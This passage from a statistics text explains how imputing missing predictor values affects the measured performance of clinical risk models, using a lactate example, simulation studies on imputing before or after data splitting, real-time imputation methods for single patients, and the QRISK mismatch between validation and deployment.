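| No gaps (full data) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.135 |
| Mean imputation | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.145 |
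| Random draws that ignore the outcome | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.154 |
| Random draws that use the outcome | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.135 |
| Random draws that use the outcome, averaged for each patient before scoring | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.127 |

Evaluating the model with mean imputation measures its pragmatic performance in a hospital that replaces missing values with the average. The model misses every death among patients without a result, because their predicted risk of 16% is below the threshold.

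Filling in missing lactate values with random draws that use the outcome recovers the ideal performance. Among patients with a result, lactate was high in 63% of those who died (60 of 95) and 22% of those who survived (90 of 405). Drawing from these proportions gives the patients without a result the same association between lactate and death. Draws that ignore the outcome give every patient without a result a 30% chance of high lactate, which removes the association in that half of the patients and lowers the AUC to 0.60.

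Averaging each patient's predicted risks across draws before calculating the AUC gives 0.78, which is higher than the model can achieve with no data missing. After many draws, the average predicted risk is 29% for each patient with no test result who died and 17% for each who survived. The predictions separate these two groups perfectly in this half of the data because the researchers used the outcomes to make them.

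### The role of the outcome

Using the outcome to fill in a missing predictor is sometimes required, though it can look like cheating because the aim is to test whether the predictor forecasts the outcome. *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler, 2023) explains when it is required and when it does harm. The paper studies regression coefficients, but its example can be extended to performance.

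In their example, the outcome is Y = 2X + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1. X is missing for 37.5% of people. A fully recorded yes-or-no variable Z affects both the size of X and its chance of being missing, so the data are missing at random (MAR). In a regression with one predictor, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is 2.5/1.25 = 2 in the full data.

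Random draws based on Z alone give X the right variance of 1.25, but the drawn values are related to Y only through Z, so the covariance falls to 1.75 and the slope to 1.4. Adding Y to the imputation model restores the covariance to 2.5 and the slope to 2. Deterministic imputation based on Z alone also gives a covariance of 1.75, but the variance is too small by the same factor, at 0.875, so the slope is still 2. Adding Y to the deterministic imputation corrects the covariance but leaves the variance too small, so the slope rises to about 2.1.

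D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues conclude that an imputation model must include the outcome if it fills in missing values with random draws, and must exclude it if it fills in fixed values. QRISK's developers first used random draws without the outcome, and the coefficient for the cholesterol ratio, a known risk factor, was 0.00. After they added the outcome, the coefficient was 3.22 for women and 3.30 for men.

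For performance the conclusion is different. Suppose a researcher tests the correct model, Y = 2X, on the same filled-in data. Its mean squared error, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, is 1 when X is known. Write σ² for this error. If X is missing and the researcher replaces it with the best estimate from the other variables, the error grows by some amount d, which is 4 here. For a linear model with normally distributed errors, the mean squared error among people with a missing X is

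- σ² + d = 5 for a fixed estimate that ignores the outcome
- σ² + 2d = 9 for a random draw that ignores the outcome, because the draw adds as much error as the estimate already had
- σ² = 1 for a random draw that uses the outcome
- σ² × σ² / (σ² + d) = 0.2 for a fixed estimate, or the average of many draws, that uses the outcome

Mixing these with the 62.5% of people whose X is known gives the following results.

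| Filled-in value | Slope (truth: 2) | Mean squared error (full data: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, outcome ignored | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Random, outcome ignored | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Random, outcome used | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed, outcome used | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Filling gaps with fixed values, without using the outcome, therefore gives the right coefficient but not the ideal performance. The resulting error of 2.5 is a fair estimate of pragmatic performance if the clinic will fill gaps in the same way. Of the methods in the table, only random draws that use the outcome get both the coefficient and the ideal performance right.

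These draws are not cheating because they are random. In the lactate example, 37% of the patients who died without a result are still assigned low lactate, and the model's predictions for them are counted as wrong, just as they would be with real results. But if most values of a predictor are missing, the "ideal" figure mainly reflects the imputation model's estimate of the link between predictor and outcome. An error in that estimate directly affects the reported performance.

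Using the outcome to fill in missing values is a mistake when estimating pragmatic performance, even with random draws. A doctor seeing a new patient does not yet know whether the patient will die, so cannot use that to fill in a missing lactate value. An evaluation that does so hides how much accuracy the model will lose at the bedside when lactate is missing.

### A simulation with 708 patients

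Wood and colleagues tested these methods in data from UK700, a British trial that gave people with psychotic illness a case manager with either a small or a large caseload. They first filled in the few values that were actually missing from the seven baseline characteristics of its 708 participants, which included a psychiatric symptom score. They then simulated a later symptom score from a known formula, deleted some baseline values, imputed them, and calculated the model's performance. They repeated this 1,000 times in each of 12 scenarios.

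In the MCAR scenarios, the researchers deleted the baseline symptom score for a random 30% of patients and two other predictors for smaller groups. For the MAR scenarios, they used a real pattern of missing data from the trial. They used characteristics such as age and sex to model which patients had no record of their father's occupation, then deleted the symptom score for the 30% or 60% whose records the model rated most likely to be missing. In some scenarios they doubled the weight of the symptom score in the formula, which made the score a strong predictor.

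They created five imputed data sets with the outcome in the imputation model and five without it. They also tried a separate model for each observation pattern, which a later section covers. The two squared error columns below come from scenarios with the strong predictor. The AUC column comes from a scenario with a yes-or-no outcome that affected 8.6% of patients.

| Method | Squared error × 100, 30% MCAR | Squared error × 100, 60% MAR | AUC, 60% MAR |
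|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 59.8 | 59.8 | 0.826 |
| Complete cases | 59.4 | 55.4 | 0.842 |
| Outcome used, performance calculated per data set and then pooled | 60.3 | 60.7 | 0.818 |
| Outcome used, predictions averaged first | 56.2 | 52.1 | 0.843 |
| Outcome ignored, performance calculated per data set and then pooled | 75.3 | 99.9 | 0.752 |
| Outcome ignored, predictions averaged first | 69.4 | 85.5 | 0.781 |
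| Separate model for each observation pattern | 67.4 | 75.3 | 0.788 |

Calculating performance in each data set and then pooling the results came close to the full-data result. The pooled estimate was slightly pessimistic with 60% missing, at 60.7 against 59.8 for the full data. One possible reason is that the MAR deletion removed the score from everyone above a cut-off, so the imputation had to extrapolate to types of patients who had no remaining scores.

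Averaging each patient's predictions before scoring gave an error of 52.1, which is 13% lower than the model's error with complete data. Judging by the separate models, a missing symptom score adds about 26, or (75.3 − 59.8)/0.6, to that patient's squared error. With this value for d and five draws, the formula for averaged draws gives an overall error of about 51, close to the observed 52.1.

The same mistake distorts calibration. Wood and colleagues also predicted satisfaction with case management in 490 trial participants, 80 of whom lacked the baseline satisfaction score. Since they tested the model on the data used to fit it, the calibration slope had to be 1. It was 1.00 when they calculated it in each imputed data set and then pooled the results. When they averaged the predictions first, it was 1.16 overall and 2.73 among the 80 patients with imputed scores.

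Complete cases (AUC 0.842) and averaged predictions (0.843) both make the model look better than it is, but for different reasons. For the complete cases, most of the excess came from refitting the model to the selected 40% of patients. When the researchers fitted the model to the imputed data and used the complete cases only for scoring, the AUC was 0.827 and the squared error 59.6. Scoring on complete cases can still inflate the AUC, however. In the scenario with 30% MAR and a more common outcome, a model fitted to the imputed data had an AUC of 0.760 on the complete cases, against 0.744 in the full data.

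The three pragmatic results range from 75.3 to 99.9 in squared error for the same patients and the same gaps, because each reflects a different way of handling missing predictors. The error is 99.9 when each prediction rests on one random draw, which adds noise. Averaging over draws reduced the error to 85.5, and is legitimate when the draws do not use the outcome. Raising the number of imputations from 5 to 50 reduced the remaining difference from the separate models but did not eliminate it. In further simulations with normally distributed data, Wood and colleagues found perfect agreement between the two approaches, except when missingness depended on the outcome or a predictor was not normally distributed. A pragmatic result therefore has little meaning unless the study specifies how it filled the gaps and the clinic uses the same method.

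All these figures measure apparent performance. Wood and colleagues considered the resulting optimism minor with 708 patients and left correcting it to later research.

### Imputing before or after splitting the data

Most researchers have a single data set for both fitting and testing, so they rely on internal validation, by cross-validation or bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, they draw patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original data set. The sample contains on average 63.2% of the patients, some more than once, and the remaining 36.8% can serve as test patients. The researchers repeat this many times and use the results to correct the apparent performance.

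When values are missing, researchers who split their data into training and test sets must decide whether to impute before or after the split. Imputing once, before any split, is quicker and simpler, but the imputation model then uses data from test patients to fill in values for training patients, and vice versa. In a small data set, some predictors are related to the outcome by chance. An imputation model that includes the outcome reproduces these chance relationships in the imputed values of both groups. The prediction model then learns them from the training patients, and they appear to hold in the test patients because of the imputed values.

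The alternative is to split the data first and then impute each training and test set separately. Wahl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of predictive performance in incomplete data*, compared imputing before and after splitting in simulated data sets of 100 to 1,000 patients, with 1 to 20 predictors and 12.5% to 75% of values missing.

- Imputing first with the outcome gave AUCs that were too high in almost all settings. The bias grew with more predictors, fewer patients, more missing values and weaker true effects.
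- Imputing first without the outcome was largely unbiased when the predictors were worthless. When they did predict the outcome, it gave AUCs that were too low, because draws without the outcome weaken the true relationship.
- Splitting first and imputing each part with its own outcomes was mostly unbiased, though somewhat pessimistic when many values were missing.

The optimism was large enough to make useless models appear to predict the outcome. When none of the ten predictors was related to the outcome, confidence intervals calculated after imputing first with the outcome lay entirely above 0.5 far too often. With the other two strategies, this happened about 5% of the time, as intended.

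This contradicts earlier advice from Wood and colleagues, who suggested that imputing the whole data set before splitting it may be most appropriate for internal validation, although they advised against this for external validation. They had not tested this advice in simulations, whereas Wahl and colleagues had, so the results from Wahl and colleagues are the better guide when the imputation model includes the outcome.

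Musoro, Zwinderman and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of prediction models based on lasso regression with multiply imputed data*, show how much the order of imputation and bootstrap sampling can matter in a real study. They predicted breathlessness six months ahead in 387 patients with chronic lung disease, starting from 45 candidate predictors with up to 19% of values missing. The apparent mean squared error was 0.905. The corrected error was 1.050 when they drew bootstrap samples from the incomplete data and imputed inside each one, and 1.021 when they imputed first and then drew the same patients from each of the ten imputed data sets.

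When they imputed first and drew different patients from each data set, the corrected error was only 0.917, as if the model had hardly been overfitted. This is probably because they averaged the ten resulting models. A given patient has about a 1 in 20,000 chance (0.368¹⁰) of being absent from all ten samples, so almost every test patient's data had also been used to fit the averaged model. In their simulations, imputing inside each bootstrap sample came closest to the true optimism but overcorrected slightly.

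Imputing before cross-validation rather than inside it matters much less if the imputation ignores the outcome. *When to Impute?* (Jaeger, Tierney and Simon, 2020) compared the two approaches, filling gaps with values from similar patients. About 90% of the simulated patients had at least one missing value. R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains, was between 0.23 and 0.44. The two estimates of R² differed by 0.012 to 0.021 on average with 100 patients, and by about 0.001 with 5,000. Imputing first took roughly a tenth of the computing time.

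The difference remained in large samples when the model was meant for a new population. Jaeger and colleagues simulated groups with different average predictor values and tested the final model in a group that was absent from the training data. With 5,000 patients, the two estimates still differed by about 0.01, and the estimate from imputing first was biased by about that much. Unlike imputing first, splitting off whole groups before imputing imitates the arrival of an unfamiliar group.

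Evidence from other kinds of preprocessing is mixed. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 data sets, finds that estimating preprocessing steps on all the data changes the AUC by less than 0.005, whereas choosing the best of several models by its test performance adds 0.040. This suggests that imputing before splitting the data is rarely the worst problem in a study. But Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, shows that steps such as rescaling and grouping rare categories can cause a large bias in either direction, even though they ignore the outcome. The risk is greatest with few patients and many variables.

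The order also made little difference in a realistic test by Wahl and colleagues. From the records of 1,258 participants in a German cohort with complete data on 15 inflammatory markers, they deleted values to match the pattern of missing data in the full cohort, where 7.2% of marker values were missing on average. All three strategies then gave similar estimates of how well the markers predicted death.

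Some current clinical studies impute missing values before splitting the data, and others do so afterwards. *Construction and validation of a machine learning model for predicting anastomotic leak*, a study of a complication of oesophageal cancer surgery, imputed the whole data set, with the outcome in the imputation model, before splitting it 70:30, and acknowledges this as a limitation. The effect was probably small because under 5% of values were missing.

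*Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* fitted the imputation model only to the training part of each split and left the outcome out. This prevents leakage, but training outcomes can legitimately be used when imputing the training data, and random draws that ignore them weaken the relationships the model is supposed to capture.

Analysts can use the training outcomes for imputation while hiding the test outcomes. In *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome*, Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede (2020) delete the test patients' outcomes, impute all remaining missing values, fit the model to the training patients, predict for the test patients, and only then restore the deleted outcomes. This treats the test patients like new patients, whose outcomes are unknown, so the result estimates pragmatic performance.

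Mertens and colleagues compared two ways of combining multiple imputations in data on 1,053 heart patients, half of whom had a missing value, nearly always because a measuring device had failed. They either averaged the predictions of separate models or averaged the coefficients to make a single model. The Brier scores hardly differed, but the predictions for individual patients did. With a single imputation, repeating the analysis with new random draws shifted the predicted risks of patients with missing values, and the middle 80% of these shifts spanned 20.6 percentage points. With 1,000 imputations, the span fell to 0.8 points when they averaged predictions, but only to 6.5 when they averaged coefficients. Predicted risks can therefore depend heavily on the random draw even when the Brier score is stable.

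Deterministic imputation avoids this problem and is easier to use on new patients. *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* recommends drawing bootstrap samples first, then imputing missing values within each sample using regression models that exclude the outcome. A hospital can then calculate a new patient's risk from the published coefficients of the imputation and prediction models, whereas standard multiple imputation requires access to the development data. In simulations based on breast cancer patients, the bias was fairly low even with 750 patients and 60% of values missing in some predictors. In the scenario with the most missing data, which affected six predictors, 57.7% of the simulated 750-patient data sets had too few complete cases to fit the model.

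The worked example in that tutorial does not quite follow its own recommendation. The test patients come from the original data set, which the researchers imputed once as a whole, so the training and test patients still share an imputation model. The researchers left the outcome out of the imputation, and the results of Jaeger and colleagues suggest that sharing a model then matters little in a data set of reasonable size.

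Imputing after splitting can produce many data sets, since 500 bootstrap samples with 10 imputations each make 5,000. *Practical guidance for validating the predictive performance* (2026) provides a workflow for such analyses in R. Wahl and colleagues found that one imputation per bootstrap sample is enough, and that computing time is better used for more bootstrap samples.

### What imputation cannot repair

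Standard multiple imputation assumes MAR. In the lactate example, it gives patients without a result the same mix of high and low lactate as patients with a result who had the same outcome. That mix is correct in version (c), where auditors missed half of the survivors, so imputation that includes the outcome restores the full table, as weighting did.

Version (d) is MNAR, because a clerk deleted half of the results that contradicted the outcome. All 35 patients who died without a result had low lactate, but imputation assigns high values to about 27 of them. All 90 survivors without a result had high lactate, but imputation assigns low values to about 79. The AUC stays at 0.82, although the true AUC is 0.70. More imputations would not correct this. Rubin's rules measure the uncertainty that remains if MAR is true, so the confidence interval could be narrow and still exclude the true AUC.

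Imputation can even make a correct result wrong. In version (b), the laboratory's software withholds half of the low lactate results. When the imputation includes the outcome, it wrongly assigns high lactate to many of the patients without a result, so the perfectly calibrated model seems to overestimate risk, as it did with weighting by outcome.

Recording more about the patient can reduce the problem. An imputation model may include variables that the prediction model lacks, such as the triage nurse's score that turned MNAR data into MAR in an earlier example. Imputation can then recover the prediction model's ideal performance, even if that model's predictors are fixed. If no such variables were recorded, researchers can only impute under several stated assumptions about the missing values and report how much the performance varies across them.

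Estimates of pragmatic performance are less vulnerable to MNAR because they do not require the filled-in values to be correct. Suppose the hospital in version (b) gives each patient without a result the average predicted risk from draws that ignore the outcome. Lactate is high in 46% of the recorded results, so these patients get a risk of 0.46 × 40% + 0.54 × 10% = 24%. Their true risk is 10%, but the model flags all 350 of them. As a result, sensitivity is 0.82 and specificity is only 0.39.

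These figures are correct for that hospital as long as its software keeps withholding results in the same way and its staff keep filling the gaps by the same method. Imputation using the outcome would have given 0.77 and 0.64, which are wrong both for this hospital and for one that obtains a lactate result for every patient, where the true values are 0.63 and 0.78.

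## Matching the evaluation to how the model will be used

A hospital that uses a prediction model also needs a rule for patients with missing predictors. Wood and colleagues estimate pragmatic performance by evaluating the model together with this rule. In version (a) of the lactate example, filling in missing values with random draws based on the outcome gave a sensitivity of 0.63. That is correct for a hospital that repeats every lost test, but about twice the 0.32 that a hospital would get if its software filled in the average. Conversely, a study that filled in the average would report 0.32, which is too low for a hospital that measures lactate in everyone and would get 0.63.

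### Model degradation and validation bias

Tsvetanova and colleagues separate two problems. Model degradation means that the model performs worse than it should under the hospital's way of handling gaps. Validation bias means that the study reports the wrong figure for that use. Let A(f, m) be the performance of model f on patients whose gaps are handled by method m. Write g for the true model (the formula that generated the data), v for the method used at validation and d for the method used at deployment. Then

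degradation = A(f, d) − A(g, d)

validation bias = A(f, v) − A(f, d)

The published figure, A(f, v), is A(g, d) plus these two terms. A better validation method can remove the bias, but removing the degradation requires a different model.

The lactate example shows why the best model depends on how it will be used. Suppose researchers fill in missing values with the average and then develop a new model on that data. It predicts risks of 11.4% for low lactate, 41.4% for high lactate and 17.6% for a filled-in average, compared with 10%, 40% and 16% for the original model. In each case, 190 of the 1,000 patients die.

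| Model | Deaths predicted if half the results are missing and replaced by the average | Deaths predicted if everyone has a result |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 175 | 190 |
| Model developed with averages filled in | 190 | 204 |

Each model predicts the right number of deaths only in the setting it was built for.

### A simulation with 600 scenarios

Tsvetanova and colleagues call methods compatible if they minimise degradation and give an unbiased estimate of performance in use. To find compatible combinations, they simulated patients with two predictors, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome that affected 20% of them. X₂ was always recorded. X₁ was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, according to the formula

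logit P(R = 1) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃Y

They drew six diagrams of what missingness could depend on, one for complete data and five from setting each of β₁, β₂ and β₃ to 0 or 0.5. They combined every mechanism at development with every mechanism at validation. They also varied whether X₁ was continuous or yes-or-no, whether its correlation with X₂ was 0 or 0.75, and whether it affected the outcome. This gave 2 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 600 scenarios. They repeated each 100 times, with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation.

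They considered five deployment strategies:

- requiring a value for every predictor
- filling in the mean, or the most common category
- deterministic regression imputation
- multiple imputation without the outcome
- pattern submodels, which are separate models for each observation pattern

The table gives results for the first strategy when the same missingness mechanism applied at development and validation. The detailed results come from scenarios with a continuous X₁, 50% missing values and a correlation of 0.75, but the researchers report similar results in other scenarios.

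| What the recording of X₁ depended on | Mechanism | Development methods with minimal degradation | Validation methods with an unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | MCAR | Complete cases, multiple imputation with the outcome, pattern submodels | The same three |
| X₂ | MAR | The same three | Multiple imputation with the outcome, and pattern submodels if X₁ and X₂ were correlated |
| X₁ and X₂ | MNAR | Complete cases, pattern submodels | None |
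| X₂ and Y | MAR if Y is known, otherwise MNAR | Multiple imputation with the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| X₁, X₂ and Y | MNAR | None | None |

The paper labels the mechanism in the third row (its diagram (d)) as MCAR in the text. This appears to be a mistake, because whether X₁ is recorded depends on its own value, which makes the data MNAR.

That row also shows why degradation and bias should be treated separately. As in version (b) of the lactate example, the complete cases preserve the relation between predictors and outcome, so they can be used to fit a model. They are unsuitable for evaluating it because their mix of patients is wrong. Multiple imputation fails for both fitting and evaluation because the data are not MAR.

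Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend multiple imputation for models that will require complete data, and the imputation has to include the outcome. In the simulation, this worked for three of the five mechanisms and failed for the two in which missingness depended on X₁ itself. They associate the failures particularly with "extreme forms of MNAR". But with β₁ at 0.5, a rise of one standard deviation in X₁ multiplies the odds of a recorded value by only 1.65. If doctors order a test mainly when they are worried, whether a result is recorded could easily depend more strongly on its value.

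The researchers report that multiple imputation with the outcome was unbiased when missingness depended on X₂ at development but on X₁, X₂ and Y at validation. This is hard to reconcile with their other findings that the same method was biased when missingness depended on all three variables at both stages, and that bias depends mainly on how researchers handle the validation data.

The results are simpler if the hospital allows missing values when it uses the model. When missing values were replaced with the mean at deployment, only mean imputation at development avoided a loss of calibration, and only mean imputation at validation correctly estimated the model's performance in use. This held for every missingness mechanism. Pattern submodels and multiple imputation without the outcome also had to be used at both development and validation if they were used at deployment.

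When data were MCAR or MAR, some alternatives came close to regression imputation. Validating with multiple imputation that included the outcome gave only a small bias, as did validating on complete data. Pattern submodels, tested as pattern submodels, also came close. Under the other three mechanisms, only regression imputation gave an unbiased result.

The weights in the simulation help explain why filling in the mean differs so much from the other methods. In the true model, both predictors have a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.75. The best guess for a missing X₁ is therefore 0.75 × X₂, so a patient without X₁ needs a weight of about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 on X₂. Regression imputation produces that weight. Filling in the mean leaves it at 0.5, so the predictions for these patients vary too little. A model developed with mean imputation gives X₂ a weight between 0.5 and 0.875,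 which is a reasonable compromise until the hospital starts recording X₁ for everyone.

Tsvetanova and colleagues found that validation bias depended mainly on how missing data were handled at validation. They therefore advise anyone testing an existing model to handle missing data the way the hospital will when it uses the model, even if the developers used a different method.

### Lung surgery patients

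The researchers then tried the methods on 6,600 patients who had part of a lung removed in Manchester or Liverpool between 2012 and 2018. Within 90 days, 204 of them (3.1%) had died. The models used 12 predictors, five of which had missing values. Diffusion capacity, a measure of how well the lungs transfer gas to the blood, was missing most often, for 1,208 patients (18%). The researchers developed models in 100 bootstrap samples and tested each one on the original patients. They could not assess how the models would perform when deployed with complete data, because the missing values were unknown.

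The results partly agreed with the simulation. Pattern submodels again had to be validated with the same method, and any other method gave very different performance. When missing values would be replaced with averages at deployment, doing the same at validation was again the safest choice. But if the researchers had also developed the model with averages, the other imputation methods gave only slightly different results.

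The simulation and surgical results differed mainly on regression imputation and multiple imputation. In the simulation, using one to estimate performance under the other gave biased results, but in the surgical data the two generally agreed closely. The surgical data were probably an easier test because the registry had already removed variables with more than 20% of values missing, whereas the main simulation results had 50% missing. Missingness also had little to do with survival, since diffusion capacity was missing for 19.6% of patients who died and 18.3% of those who survived. The close agreement therefore does not show that the two methods are interchangeable when a predictor is often missing or when whether it is recorded depends strongly on the outcome.

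### Limits of the matching rule

The advice to match validation to deployment is partly true by definition. Tsvetanova and colleagues defined deployment performance as performance in the validation data with missing values handled by the deployment method; they did not deploy any model. Validation with the same method therefore has zero bias, as they acknowledge, because it repeats the same calculation on the same data. The simulation's contribution is to show which other methods give similar estimates and which do not.

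Their definition of degradation also fits poorly with some of their results. If data are MCAR, multiple imputation with the outcome recovers the true weights almost exactly in 100,000 patients. The resulting model should then perform like the true model under any deployment strategy, so by their definition it should show almost no degradation. Yet they report that its calibration degrades when the hospital fills in averages. This makes sense if the comparison is with a model that is well calibrated for that use, which the true model may not be. In the lactate example, the true model predicts only 175 deaths when the software fills in averages, but 190 patients die.

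Even when validation handles missing values the same way the hospital will, performance can still differ if the pattern of missing data changes. Suppose researchers validate the lactate model with half the samples missing, fill in averages as the hospital will do, and report a sensitivity of 0.32. If the hospital loses only 10% of samples, the sensitivity will be 0.57. Tsvetanova and colleagues and Wood and colleagues both assume that the missing data in their studies are representative of those in future use, which is false if recording practices change after deployment. In the doctoral thesis *Handling missing data when validating and deploying clinical prediction models*, Tsvetanova (2024) concludes more cautiously that matching "can offer protection against bias".

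The simulation also had only two predictors, one of them always recorded, and used only regression models for prediction and imputation. A machine-learning model may respond differently to a filled-in average, especially if it can use that exact value as a sign that the test is missing. The samples were so large that random error hardly mattered, but in a validation study with 50 deaths, the difference between two imputation methods could be smaller than the margin of error.

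These limits affect how far the numerical results generalise, but not the basic case for matching. A study that reproduces the hospital's procedure for handling missing data on representative patients measures the performance the hospital will get, even if the procedure is poor. Researchers can then compare several procedures and recommend the best one.

### Filling gaps for one new patient

A researcher can fit a new imputation model to thousands of validation patients, but a doctor has only one patient at a time.

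Hoogland, van Barreveld and colleagues (2020) compared methods for handling missing predictor values that work for a single patient. Statistics Views' *Layman’s abstract for paper on handling missing predictor values* describes three groups of methods. A patient over 65 with no lactate result can illustrate them. As in the earlier example, half of such patients have high lactate.

- A submodel leaves lactate out and predicts death from age alone. If lactate is the only thing that affects the risk of death, it gives 25%.
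- Marginalisation calculates the risk for each possible lactate value and averages the results by their probability: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.
- Imputation fills in a plausible value and uses the original model. A single expected value of 0.5 gives 21%, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Averaging the risks from many random draws gives 25%.

Hoogland and colleagues tested these approaches in a simulation and in a large Dutch study of patients with implanted defibrillators. The imputation methods performed best overall. They also let doctors keep using the original model and see which value the software has assumed. The researchers argue that validation studies should use such methods too, because validation should resemble practice as closely as possible.

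Submodels and imputation can be closely related. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* proposes a submodel whose weights are those of the original model plus a correction, like the 0.375 added to 0.5 to give 0.875 above. The correction comes from a linear regression of the missing predictors on the recorded ones. In the paper's simulations, this submodel performed very similarly to imputation with fixed chained equations. It also performed better than an existing submodel method when predictors were distributed differently in the new population, because it estimates the correction from that population.

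Multiple imputation can also work for a single patient if the hospital has the imputation models built during development. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* takes this approach for patients in hospital with covid-19. The imputation models include the outcome but work without it for a new patient, presumably because chained equations can treat it as one more missing value. Five random draws of the missing values give five predicted risks, and the doctor sees their average and range.

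Software can make it easy to break the rule by accident. *Handling missing data*, a guide to pminternal, an R package for internal validation, simulates 800 patients with five predictors. It then deletes the values of three predictors, each for its own random sample of 200 patients, which leaves 344 patients with complete data. The guide uses cross-validation to compare two ways of handling the missing values.

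| Data and method | C statistic (AUC) | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 0.802 | 0.164 | 1.07 |
| Multiple imputation, predictions averaged | 0.819 | 0.161 | 1.31 |
| Pattern submodels | 0.766 | 0.176 | 1.05 |

With multiple imputation, the model appears to perform better after losing data. The likely cause is the example code, which includes the outcome in the imputation model and gives it the test patients' outcomes. The code then averages each patient's predictions, the mistake that inflated performance in the simulation by Wood and colleagues. The guide says users can change which variables the imputation uses, but does not comment on the improbable result. The pattern submodels do not use test outcomes, and their 0.766 is a realistic estimate.

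### Real-time imputation

Real-time imputation means filling in a patient's missing values at the moment the software calculates the risk. Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice*, compared two methods in patients referred to a Dutch hospital for cardiovascular assessment. One was mean imputation. The other, joint modelling imputation, treats all the variables as normally distributed and fills in the expected value given whatever is on record:

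E(missing | recorded) = μₘ + Σₘᵣ Σᵣᵣ⁻¹ (xᵣ − μᵣ)

Here xᵣ holds the patient's recorded values, μₘ and μᵣ are the population means of the missing and recorded variables, and the Σ's contain their variances and covariances. The software has to store only these means and covariances, not individual patients' records, and it doesn't use the outcome.

The researchers developed a model on all but one of 12,616 patients, deleted some of the remaining patient's predictor values, filled them in and calculated the patient's risk. They repeated this for every patient. With complete data, the model had a c statistic of 0.705.

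In one scenario, every patient lacked smoking status, diabetes status, use of blood pressure drugs and both cholesterol measurements. The researchers measured the average squared change in the model's weighted sum caused by filling in these values. It was 0.130 with mean imputation, 0.126 with joint modelling based on the model's other predictors, and 0.101 when joint modelling also used other information in the patient's record. The c statistic was 0.68 with mean imputation and 0.70 with the best version of joint modelling, and the calibration slopes were 0.92 and 1.01 respectively.

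The small difference in the c statistic offers limited reassurance, because a model with only age and sex already had a c statistic of 0.679 and the other predictors could add little to the ranking. When age and sex were the missing predictors, the c statistic was 0.61 with mean imputation and 0.67 with joint modelling that used the additional information.

Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*, reached a more favourable conclusion about simple methods. They compared five ways of handling missing values in registries of 419,533 Swedish and 226,953 Scottish patients with diabetes. The c statistics were similar for all five, at about 0.82 in Sweden and 0.74 in Scotland. Differences appeared only when they deleted values of the most important predictor, age. This supports using medians when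 minor predictors are missing and the goal is to rank patients by risk, but similar c statistics don't show that each patient gets nearly the same predicted risk with every method.

An earlier analysis by the Utrecht group, *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models* (Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues, 2021), examined the errors in the filled-in values. It found that joint modelling and separate regressions for each predictor gave the smallest errors, although for some predictors they were only slightly more accurate than filling in the mean. The more complex methods were most useful when several predictors were missing.

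The imputation model can also transfer badly to a new hospital. Nijman and colleagues (2020) took the means and covariances from a second Utrecht cohort of 3,880 patients with very different characteristics. With five predictors missing, the error rose from 0.130 to 0.193 for mean imputation and from 0.101 to 0.159 for the best version of joint modelling. Calibration worsened, while the c statistic hardly changed. Adding local patients to the second cohort helped, but using local data alone worked best.

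A validation study should therefore use the same imputation parameters as the hospital, not just the same method. If the hospital will use means and covariances supplied by the developers, the study should use them too. Re-estimating them from the validation patients would hide the loss in performance from applying the developers' estimates to a new population. If the hospital plans to update the estimates locally, the validation should include that update.

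One weakness of the 2020 study is that 16% of patients in the main cohort and 27% in the second already had missing values. The researchers filled these in once and treated the filled-in values as true, which may have favoured methods that use the same relationships between variables as the filling-in did.

### The QRISK mismatch

QRISK, the British model for cardiovascular risk, is an example of a model whose development, validation and use follow different rules for missing data. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) used records of 7.89 million patients from 981 general practices to develop the third version, and 2.67 million from another 328 practices to validate it. The cholesterol ratio was recorded for only about 40% of women and 38% of men in the development data. Only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men had complete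 records of body mass index, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure and smoking status.

The QRISK researchers filled in missing values with five imputations and included the outcome in the development imputation model. They also used multiple imputation for the validation patients. Harrell's C, a version of the AUC that allows for different lengths of follow-up, was 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men. These figures estimate ideal performance, but the QRISK calculator replaces missing measurements with the average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, according to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019).

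Pate and colleagues tested how much this matters in a different database of English general practices. They built models with the same kinds of predictors as QRISK, adding further risk factors, calendar year and region. They then applied the fullest model to 200,000 women and 200,000 men twice, once replacing missing values with averages, as the calculator does, and once with a single set of random draws from multiple imputation as a stand-in for real measurements.

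The last two rows of the table cover patients with a predicted risk of 9% to 10% under a model with QRISK2's predictors, just below the 10% threshold at which English guidelines recommended offering a statin. They show the range of the middle 95% of these patients' risks under the fullest model.

| Measure | Averages filled in | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell's C, women | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Harrell's C, men | 0.84 | 0.85 |
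| Uno's C, women | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Uno's C, men | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Range of risks, women | 4.6–15.5% | 4.4–16.3% |
| Range of risks, men | 5.1–13.7% | 4.6–15.8% |

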